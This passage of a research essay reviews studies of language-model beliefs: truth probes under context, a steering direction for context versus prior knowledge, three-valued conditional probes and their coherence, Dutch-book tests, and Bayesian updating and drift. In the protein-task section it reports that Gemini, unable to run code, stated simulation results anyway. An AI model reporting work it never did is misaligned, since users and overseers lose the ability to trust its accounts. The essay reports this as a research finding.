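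*How Context Shapes Truth* comes closest to a replication, although it measures how context changes the truth direction rather than a statement's position along it. It covers four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The study asked each model to support and to refute each statement, with and without context, and took the difference between the "true" and "false" activations. The directions with and without context were almost perpendicular in early layers and became closer in the middle layers, but never coincided.

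The study also compared relevant context with five substitutes, from random letters to passages meant for other statements. Relevant context produced a significantly larger change in either the angle or the length of the difference in 143 of 160 comparisons. This partly weakens the finding that gibberish has as much effect as evidence. But using two measures gave each comparison two chances of a positive result, and the results for angle alone were mixed. In the two smaller models, random text often turned the direction further than relevant text did. Even in Llama, random letters turned it about 10 degrees further than relevant company descriptions did in a dataset on corporate lobbying.

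Context that contradicted the model's knowledge had the most consistent effect. In Llama, it turned the direction 13 to 22 degrees further than any of the substitutes did. Ying and colleagues showed that the angle between two directions reveals little by itself about how they sort statements, so these figures can't be converted into premise effects.

### A switch between the text and the model's own knowledge

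E3 and E4 assume that a model has one way of treating premises. It may instead have a setting that the prompt can change. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false context, such as "The capital of France is London", with an instruction either to ignore it or to rely on it alone, and then asked for the capital. A model succeeded on an item only if it answered "Paris" when told to ignore the context and "London" when told to rely on it. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on about 90% or more of the items like those it had trained on.

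Minder and colleagues copied activations between the two kinds of prompt and found that layers 12 to 16 largely determined which source the model would use, while later layers supplied the answer. They also found a single direction at layer 16 that encoded the choice. When they removed the instruction and set the position along that direction to −6 for prior knowledge or 6 for context, the model succeeded on 83% of the items, compared with 95% with the instruction. The same direction worked in the version without fine-tuning, which succeeded on 73%. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

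The same model can either accept a premise or weigh it, and a prompt with no instruction may lead it to do something in between. An average over many items could then give intermediate values of both E3 and E4, even if the model either accepted or weighed each individual premise.

Minder and colleagues measured the model's answers but did not take readings along a truth direction. A model that answers "London" when told to rely on the context may only be following the instruction. Their direction also worked best when the model could copy its answer from the context, and less is known about cases where it has to draw an inference. A useful experiment would repeat the five versions of each text with their direction set to each value. If truth readings follow the setting, the premise effect should nearly vanish when the direction is set to prior knowledge, and E3 should fall to zero when it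 is set to context. If the answers change but the truth readings stay the same, the setting controls only what the model reports.

### Measuring unconditional belief

A prompt without a premise still has a context. In EntailmentBank's premise-free version, the question and both possible answers still come before the statement. In a chat, the context includes the developer's instructions and the earlier turns, and readings can reverse during a long conversation. Poulis and colleagues found that even an instruction that adds no information can change the truth direction. So a single reading of p(h) applies to one context, and a researcher needs evidence that the context doesn't matter before calling it P(h).

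One remedy is to take many readings. Suppose a researcher measures belief in a hypothesis after each of twenty different irrelevant passages, and the readings average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The average is a better estimate of unconditional belief than any one reading, and the standard deviation indicates how much a single reading can be trusted. If a real premise then moves the reading to 0.76, the change is well within the range that irrelevant text produces. A reading of 0.95 would be more than three standard deviations above the average, which would be good evidence that the model had responded to the premise's content.

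Another remedy is to put the hypothesis before the premise. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the premise can't affect the reading for the hypothesis. "The ferry will sail today" gives exactly the same reading whether or not the next sentence is about the storm. This protects the measurement of P(h), but it can't show whether the model still believes the hypothesis after reading the premise.

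To test whether a direction records belief, a researcher could introduce the premise in two ways. One prompt contains "Suppose that the storm has passed", followed by a question or two and then an end to the supposition. In the other, a reliable speaker reports that the storm has passed, and the same number of words on another subject follow. The researcher then presents the hypothesis again in both prompts. If the direction records belief, the reading should return to its original level after the supposition and stay high after the report. If the reading stayed high in both prompts, the direction would be recording what the text has mentioned, and if it fell back in both, the direction would be recording only the latest sentence.

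Current evidence suggests that a probe trained on isolated statements doesn't measure unconditional belief once other text surrounds the statement. Schouten and colleagues argue that if a probe's readings are incoherent, using it to attribute beliefs that explain the model's behaviour misrepresents the model. This criticism seems fair for the Llama 2 and OLMo probes, especially those trained without premises. The probes' readings shift in the right direction in response to evidence, but they also shift too easily in response to text that isn't evidence.

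Similarly, a reading of h after q estimates P(h | q) only if the model took q as true, and neither the premise effect nor a low E3 can establish that it did. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a probe on the conditional sentence itself.

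## Whether conditional beliefs form a consistent set of probabilities

Researchers can measure a model's belief in h given q in at least four ways. They can probe a sentence such as "Given that the storm has passed, the ferry will sail." They can put q in the prompt and then measure belief in h, as Schouten and colleagues did. They can measure belief in "q and h" and divide it by belief in q, or they can ask the model for a number.

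If a model's degrees of belief obey the probability rules and all four methods measure them well, the methods should give the same result. Suppose someone is walking to a bakery. Let q be "the flour delivery came" and h be "there is rye bread today".

| | Rye bread | No rye bread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour came | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| No flour | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |

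The probability of rye bread given that the flour came is

P(h | q) = P(q and h) / P(q) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

Without the flour, the probability of h is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25. The unconditional probability, 0.65, must be the average of 0.75 and 0.25, weighted by how likely each case is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65). A claim and its denial therefore can't both be evidence for h. The picture descriptions raised belief in a hypothesis whether the text called them correct or incorrect, which appears to break this rule.

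Each method has a weakness. Putting q in a prompt also gives the model evidence that somebody wrote q, which can carry more information than q alone. For example, a baker who volunteers that the flour came may be about to say that the oven is broken, so a sensible customer's belief might end up below 0.75. Division magnifies small errors when q is improbable. If belief in q is 0.05 and belief in "q and h" is 0.04, the ratio is 0.8, but an error of 0.01 in the belief in q changes it to 0.67 or 1. For the method of asking, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that the order of the questions substantially changed the probabilities models stated.

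### Why "if q, h" can't be an ordinary proposition

A more basic problem with probing the conditional sentence "if q, then h" is that a truth probe treats it as either true or false, and the philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that the probability of such a sentence can't in general equal P(h | q).

Suppose "if the flour came, there is rye bread" is an ordinary proposition, and that any rational person's probability for it equals their conditional probability, whatever else they know. Someone who has already seen the rye bread is certain of it, with or without the flour, so they give the conditional a probability of 1. Someone who has seen that there is none gives it 0. The person still walking to the bakery should average over these two possibilities:

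0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.65

But 0.65 is the probability of rye bread alone, and the conditional probability is 0.75. The same steps work for any q and h that leave both outcomes open, so P(h | q) would always equal P(h) and nothing could be evidence for anything else. Philosophers call this a triviality result because of that absurd consequence.

The conditional of elementary logic is false only when q is true and h is false, so its probability is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. A probe trained on labels of that kind would output the wrong probability even if it worked perfectly.

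One way out is to deny that a conditional always has a truth value. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the betting account of probability, proposed in the 1930s that a conditional is neither true nor false when its premise is false. It then behaves like a bet that is off if the flour doesn't come. Over 100 mornings like this one, the bet wins 60 times, loses 20 times and ends in a refund 20 times. A fair price for a $1 payout is 60 / 80, or $0.75, which is the conditional probability. In general, the probability of a three-valued conditional is

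true share / (true share + false share)

Lewis's argument now fails at the averaging step. The bet stands on 60 of the 65 mornings with rye bread, but on only 20 of the 35 without it, so the weights should be 60/80 and 20/80. This gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. The drawback is that conditionals no longer obey all the ordinary probability rules.

### A probe with three answers

Samantha Dies, Branden Fitelson and Tina Eliassi-Rad apply this idea to language models in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models released between February 2024 and March 2025. The models come from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families and have 3 to 72 billion parameters.

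The statements cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Some are true (Surat is in India), some are false (Palembang is in the Dominican Republic), and others are about things that don't exist. For example, "Norminsk" and "Jamoates" are names generated from the letter patterns of real place names, so a model should neither believe nor disbelieve that one is in the other.

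The main probe takes the activations of all of a statement's tokens and returns three shares, for true, false and neither, which add up to 1. The researchers count the statement as a belief, a disbelief or a suspended judgement according to which share is largest. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that even calibrated shares need not be the model's own degrees of belief, because the training labels are the real truth values.

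For conditional belief, they trained another probe on 6,750 sentences of the form "Given x, P." They took the labels from a truth table by the logicians Cooper and Cantwell:

| x | "Given x, P" |
|---|---|
| True | Same value as P |
| Neither | Same value as P |
| False | Neither |

De Finetti's own table would also give "neither" when x is neither. Dies and colleagues preferred this version because they wanted to use suspended judgements as premises.

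The labels depend only on whether each of the two statements is true. "Given that Surat is in India, Lima is in Peru" counts as true, although Surat's location is not evidence for Lima's. The training data therefore include no cases in which one statement is evidence for another, so any sensitivity to evidence in the probe must come from the model's activations.

### From a threshold to graded stability

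According to the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, believing a claim outright means giving it a probability above some threshold. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb adds a condition. A belief must also stay above the threshold given any claim that the believer does not disbelieve:

P(P-claim | x) > t for every such x

Here t is the threshold and the P-claim is the belief under test. Dies and colleagues give the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but has not ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

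A belief fails Leitgeb's test if its probability falls below a threshold under even one condition. Graded stability is instead the share of conditions under which the probability stays above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, and the probability that Oslo is in Norway is 0.93, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.61 given four other claims, but 0.20 given that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief fails Leitgeb's test, but its graded stability is 4/5, or 0.8.

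Dies and colleagues set the threshold separately for each model and domain, at the lowest true share of any statement that the probe classified as a belief. Because the probe has three classes, a statement can be classified as a belief with a true share of little more than a third, and the thresholds ranged from 0.357 to 0.557. In some settings, a belief could therefore "survive" with a true share of 0.40, which most people would call doubt.

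Stability was highest for cities, where a typical model averaged 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. The strength of a belief explained only part of the variation in its stability (a median of 39% to 47%, depending on the domain). Some of the remaining variation was systematic, because the same claims tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models (median correlations of 0.23 to 0.31). But all the models were tested on the same sentences with the same kind of probe, so some of this similarity may come from the wording.

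The choice of conditions makes the scores harder to interpret. Each belief about a city was tested against about 1,200 conditions. Roughly half concerned invented places, and nearly all the rest concerned other cities, since each real city appears in only about four statements. A coherent believer's view of Oslo shouldn't change given that Surat is in India. A low score in this domain may therefore reflect the sensitivity to irrelevant text that Schouten and colleagues found, rather than how the model handles rival claims about the same city.

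### Why supporting evidence cannot raise the score

Dies and colleagues use the conditional's true share as their estimate of conditional probability, without dividing it by the sum of the true and false shares. In the bakery example, "given that the flour came, there is rye bread" has a true share of 0.60, a false share of 0.20 and a neither share of 0.20. The conditional probability is 0.60 divided by 0.80, or 0.75, but their estimate would be 0.60.

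That is lower than the 0.65 for rye bread alone, so the flour's arrival would seem to count against rye bread. With a threshold of 0.62, the belief would fail the test because of a fact that supports it. An irrelevant premise would also lower the estimate. If flour and rye bread were independent, the conditional probability would stay at 0.65, but the true share would be 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52.

Different numbers would not solve the problem, because it comes from the paper's truth table. A conditional there is true only if its conclusion is true, so a coherent set of readings can't give the conditional a larger true share than the conclusion has alone. The estimate can therefore fall when evidence counts against a belief, but it can't coherently rise when evidence supports one. Depending on the model and domain, the probe gave the conditional the larger share in 2.1% to 13.4% of pairs, and the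 paper's coherence test counts each of these as a violation.

Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is not the standard probability of a three-valued conditional. They wanted a quantity on the same scale as the threshold, which comes from undivided true shares. They also wanted a shift from "true" to "neither" to count against a belief, and a probe with three classes is easier to train than one with more. These are reasonable grounds for a measure of whether a belief persists. The cap matters less when the model is nearly certain of the premise, because little of the conditional's share then goes to "neither", but the estimate still shouldn't be read as P(h | q).

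Their alternative estimator does allow support to raise belief. It probes "x and P" with nine classes, one for each combination of values, and calculates

P(P-claim | x) = (TT + NT) / (TT + NT + TF + NF)

where NT, for example, is the share for "x is neither and P is true". For the bakery this gives 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), the correct 0.75. However, swapping the sentence to "P and x" changed the estimates, which should be impossible for a conjunction.

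This estimator also put most stability scores close to 1, probably partly because it removes the "neither" share from the conditional but not from the threshold. For example, shares of 0.36 for true, 0.04 for false and 0.60 for neither become a conditional probability of 0.90, which passes a threshold of 0.50, although a single statement with the same shares would not count as a belief. Still, the two estimators ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.81, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

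### How close the probes came to coherence

For each pair of statements, the probes return nine numbers, three shares each for the premise, the conclusion and the conditional. Dies and colleagues prove that a single distribution could produce all nine if and only if four conditions hold.

- The conditional's true share is no larger than the conclusion's.
- The conditional's false share is no larger than the conclusion's.
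- The conditional's neither share is at least the premise's false share.
- The conditional's neither share is at most the premise's false share plus the conclusion's neither share.

The proof uses the fact that probabilities can't be negative. In the bakery example, the conclusion's true share exceeds the conditional's by 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05, which is the probability of rye bread without a flour delivery. If the conditional had a true share of 0.70, that probability would be −0.05. Each of the four conditions rules out a negative probability in this way, and when all four hold, the proof shows how to build a suitable distribution.

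At most 0.21% of pairs met all four conditions for any combination of model and domain. This result is less serious than it looks because the test allows very little error. For example, if the premise has a false share of 0.01 and the conclusion has a neither share of 0.01, the conditional's neither share must be between 0.01 and 0.02. A separately trained probe will seldom give a value in that range, and the conditional's neither share was too high in 68% to 97% of pairs.

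Dies and colleagues therefore also measured how much the nine numbers would have to change to become coherent. The root-mean-square change per number had a median of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. They call these changes modest, which is fair as an average. But if only two of the nine numbers needed to change, 0.062 would mean changing each by about 0.13, easily enough to move a belief across the threshold.

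The distance can also easily be small when everything is nearly certain. Suppose the premise and the conclusion both have shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the conditional has 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03. These readings break two of the four conditions, but the distance is less than 0.01. Shuffling the conditionals among pairs would give a baseline. If the distance hardly grew after shuffling, it would be little evidence about whether the beliefs fit together.

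Coherence within each pair of claims also doesn't guarantee coherence overall. For example, someone could give each of three claims a probability of 0.5 and believe that any two of them always have opposite truth values. This is possible for any two of the claims but not for all three, because at least two must have the same truth value. Dies and colleagues tested only pairs, and they point out that a model's whole set of beliefs could still be inconsistent.

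### Beliefs under pressure

To check whether stability is related to behaviour, they paired beliefs of nearly equal strength but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged it three times by asking, for example, whether it was sure. They measured how much the probability of the model's first answer changed after each challenge, on average. If that probability goes from 0.95 to 0.85, then 0.90, then 0.80, the changes are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, and the average is about 0.083.

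The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 of the 36, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. The median difference was between 0.011 and 0.026, depending on the domain. So the pattern is consistent but small, and it was weaker in models without instruction tuning.

The challenges contain no evidence about cities or medicines, so they test resistance to pressure rather than conditional belief. The measure also counts a model as having moved when it becomes more certain. The result still matters because a property of the activations predicted behaviour that belief strength alone did not. Giving the model real evidence, such as an atlas entry for the city, would test more directly whether the probe measures P(h | q).

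### Bets that lose whatever happens

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used Dutch books to test the probabilities that models state. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the believer but together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay $1.10 for two tickets that each pay $1 if their outcome happens, though at most one can.

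Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B about future events and checked their answers against three rules. Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, a film shouldn't be more likely to score at least 95% than at least 90%, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1. When every question came in a separate conversation, for almost every combination of model and rule, the answers allowed a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions shared a conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

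Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. This is plausible, though a model that can see its earlier answers may simply subtract them from 1, which requires arithmetic but not necessarily a prior belief. The test is also as strict as the exact test of the probes, since probabilities of 0.60 and 0.61 for the same event are enough to guarantee a small loss.

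They then tested updating. In one task, models classified fictional proteins from measurements, with all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. After one measurement, the correct probabilities for the two leading proteins were 0.967 and 0.033, because the result was about 29 times as likely for one as for the other. Gemma answered 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, but got both exactly right when it reasoned first.

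A harder version of the problem had no exact formula and needed a simulation. Gemini identified this but could not run code. It reported simulation results anyway and gave a protein a probability of 0.847, when the correct value was 0.261. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and answered 0.266. Coherence therefore depended heavily on the resources a model had when it answered.

### When incoherent updates are more accurate

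When no correct answer is available, researchers can compare a model's update with its own earlier judgements. They ask the model how likely each hypothesis is and how likely the evidence would be under each one, then use Bayes' rule to calculate what it should conclude. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, call the difference between this result and the model's actual conclusion the information processing gap. Some of their methods for having models incorporate evidence produced nearly perfect updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task.

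Inconsistent probabilities can be more accurate than consistent ones. For example, a doctor might think that a patient has a 50% chance of having an illness, and that a positive test is nine times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't. Bayes' rule then gives a 90% chance of illness after a positive test. If a positive test is really only twice as likely in ill people, the right answer is 67%. A doctor who says 70% contradicts their own figures but is much closer to the truth than one who says 90%. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

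The model may also never have believed the stated figure of nine. Its conclusion may draw on experience with many similar cases that it can't turn into an accurate ratio. Its belief would then be inconsistent with a poor report of the grounds for that belief.

Someone who expects a coin to land heads 80% of the time, for no good reason, can still update that belief coherently. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule from their starting beliefs, and attributed most of the errors in their coin experiments to poor priors. Larger models also seem to update more coherently. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how closely models' changes of belief matched the changes their own judgements implied, and this measure correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

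### Beliefs that drift in a predictable direction

Beliefs should also be consistent over time. The person walking to the bakery expects their belief in rye bread to be 0.75 if they hear that the flour came and 0.25 if they hear that it didn't. The average of these, weighted by how likely each piece of news is, is 0.65, their present belief. More generally, a coherent believer can expect their belief to change, but can't expect it to rise or fall on average, because they should then have changed it already. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Overreaction violates this property, since a belief that moves too far will predictably move part of the way back. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models overreacted to new data in this sense.

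Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested whether the probabilities that models give to answers drift. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the prompt. These answers are random draws from the model's own probabilities and add no information about the question, so on average the probabilities shouldn't change. But they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting a few separately sampled answers in the prompt at the start reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to match its own later probabilities.

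Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief that it can't reach immediately. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful for the basic version of the method, which leaves out the sampled answers at the start. On a set of common-sense questions, the long sequences were 50.0% accurate, compared with 78.0% for asking once. Accuracy fell by 15 and 18 percentage points on the other two sets. If the model's true belief emerged only after it had settled, it would be odd for that belief to be so much less accurate than its first answer. The model may instead have been settling into a repetitive pattern.

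Starting with five sampled answers gave the same accuracy as asking a single question, so stability need not reduce accuracy. But stability alone proves little, because a program that always gave every option a probability of 25% would never drift. Kim and colleagues treat this property as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

### What incoherence counts against

Whether a failed test counts against the model's beliefs depends on which other results disagree. The three-valued readings are almost never exactly coherent, but this counts mainly against the measure, because the numbers come from separately trained probes, each with its own errors, and the estimate can't represent supporting evidence without breaking the rules of probability. Even a person with perfectly coherent beliefs would fail the same test if two slightly inaccurate instruments measured those beliefs.

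*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the measurements. It probed models that choose flights for a user, both for their beliefs about the user's preferences and for the choices those beliefs imply. Errors in the probed choices predicted errors in the actual choices, but errors in the probed beliefs did not. Either the probe missed the beliefs the models used, or the models chose without using such beliefs. Incoherence in the probed beliefs would therefore be weak evidence about how the models decide.

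Some incoherence is not evidence against the beliefs or the measure. Two conversations may contain two believers, as Smolin and Wilder's results suggested, and one person's probability for a claim need not add up to 1 with another person's probability for its negation. A reading of h after q may also differ from the ratio because a premise in a prompt is testimony. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) argues that a general-purpose model can at best approximate Bayesian learning, and that researchers should therefore check the consequences that matter in practice and accept some other deviations.

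Incoherence counts against the claim that a model has degrees of belief when it appears within one conversation, affects both answers and decisions, and is large enough to change what the model does. The protein task comes close to meeting these conditions. By the end of the task, models that answered without reasoning gave the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner did. But few people could do these calculations in their heads either, so failure on easy cases would be much stronger evidence against the claim.

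Sobotka and colleagues define one coherence measure for both the beliefs that models state and those that probes read during the same games, which offers a way to separate the explanations. A simple experiment could extend this to all four ways of measuring P(h | q). A researcher would give a model records of 100 mornings at an invented bakery, in the proportions of the table above, so that the correct conditional probability is known to be about 0.75. They would then ask the model for the probability, offer it bets that are off if no flour comes, probe the conditional and probe the conjunction. If the bets and the stated number imply 0.75 and only the conditional's true share is 0.60, that estimate is wrong. If the model bets as though the probability were 0.75, says 0.40 in the same conversation and treats both the arrival and the absence of flour as evidence for rye bread, no single set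 of probabilities would describe its beliefs.
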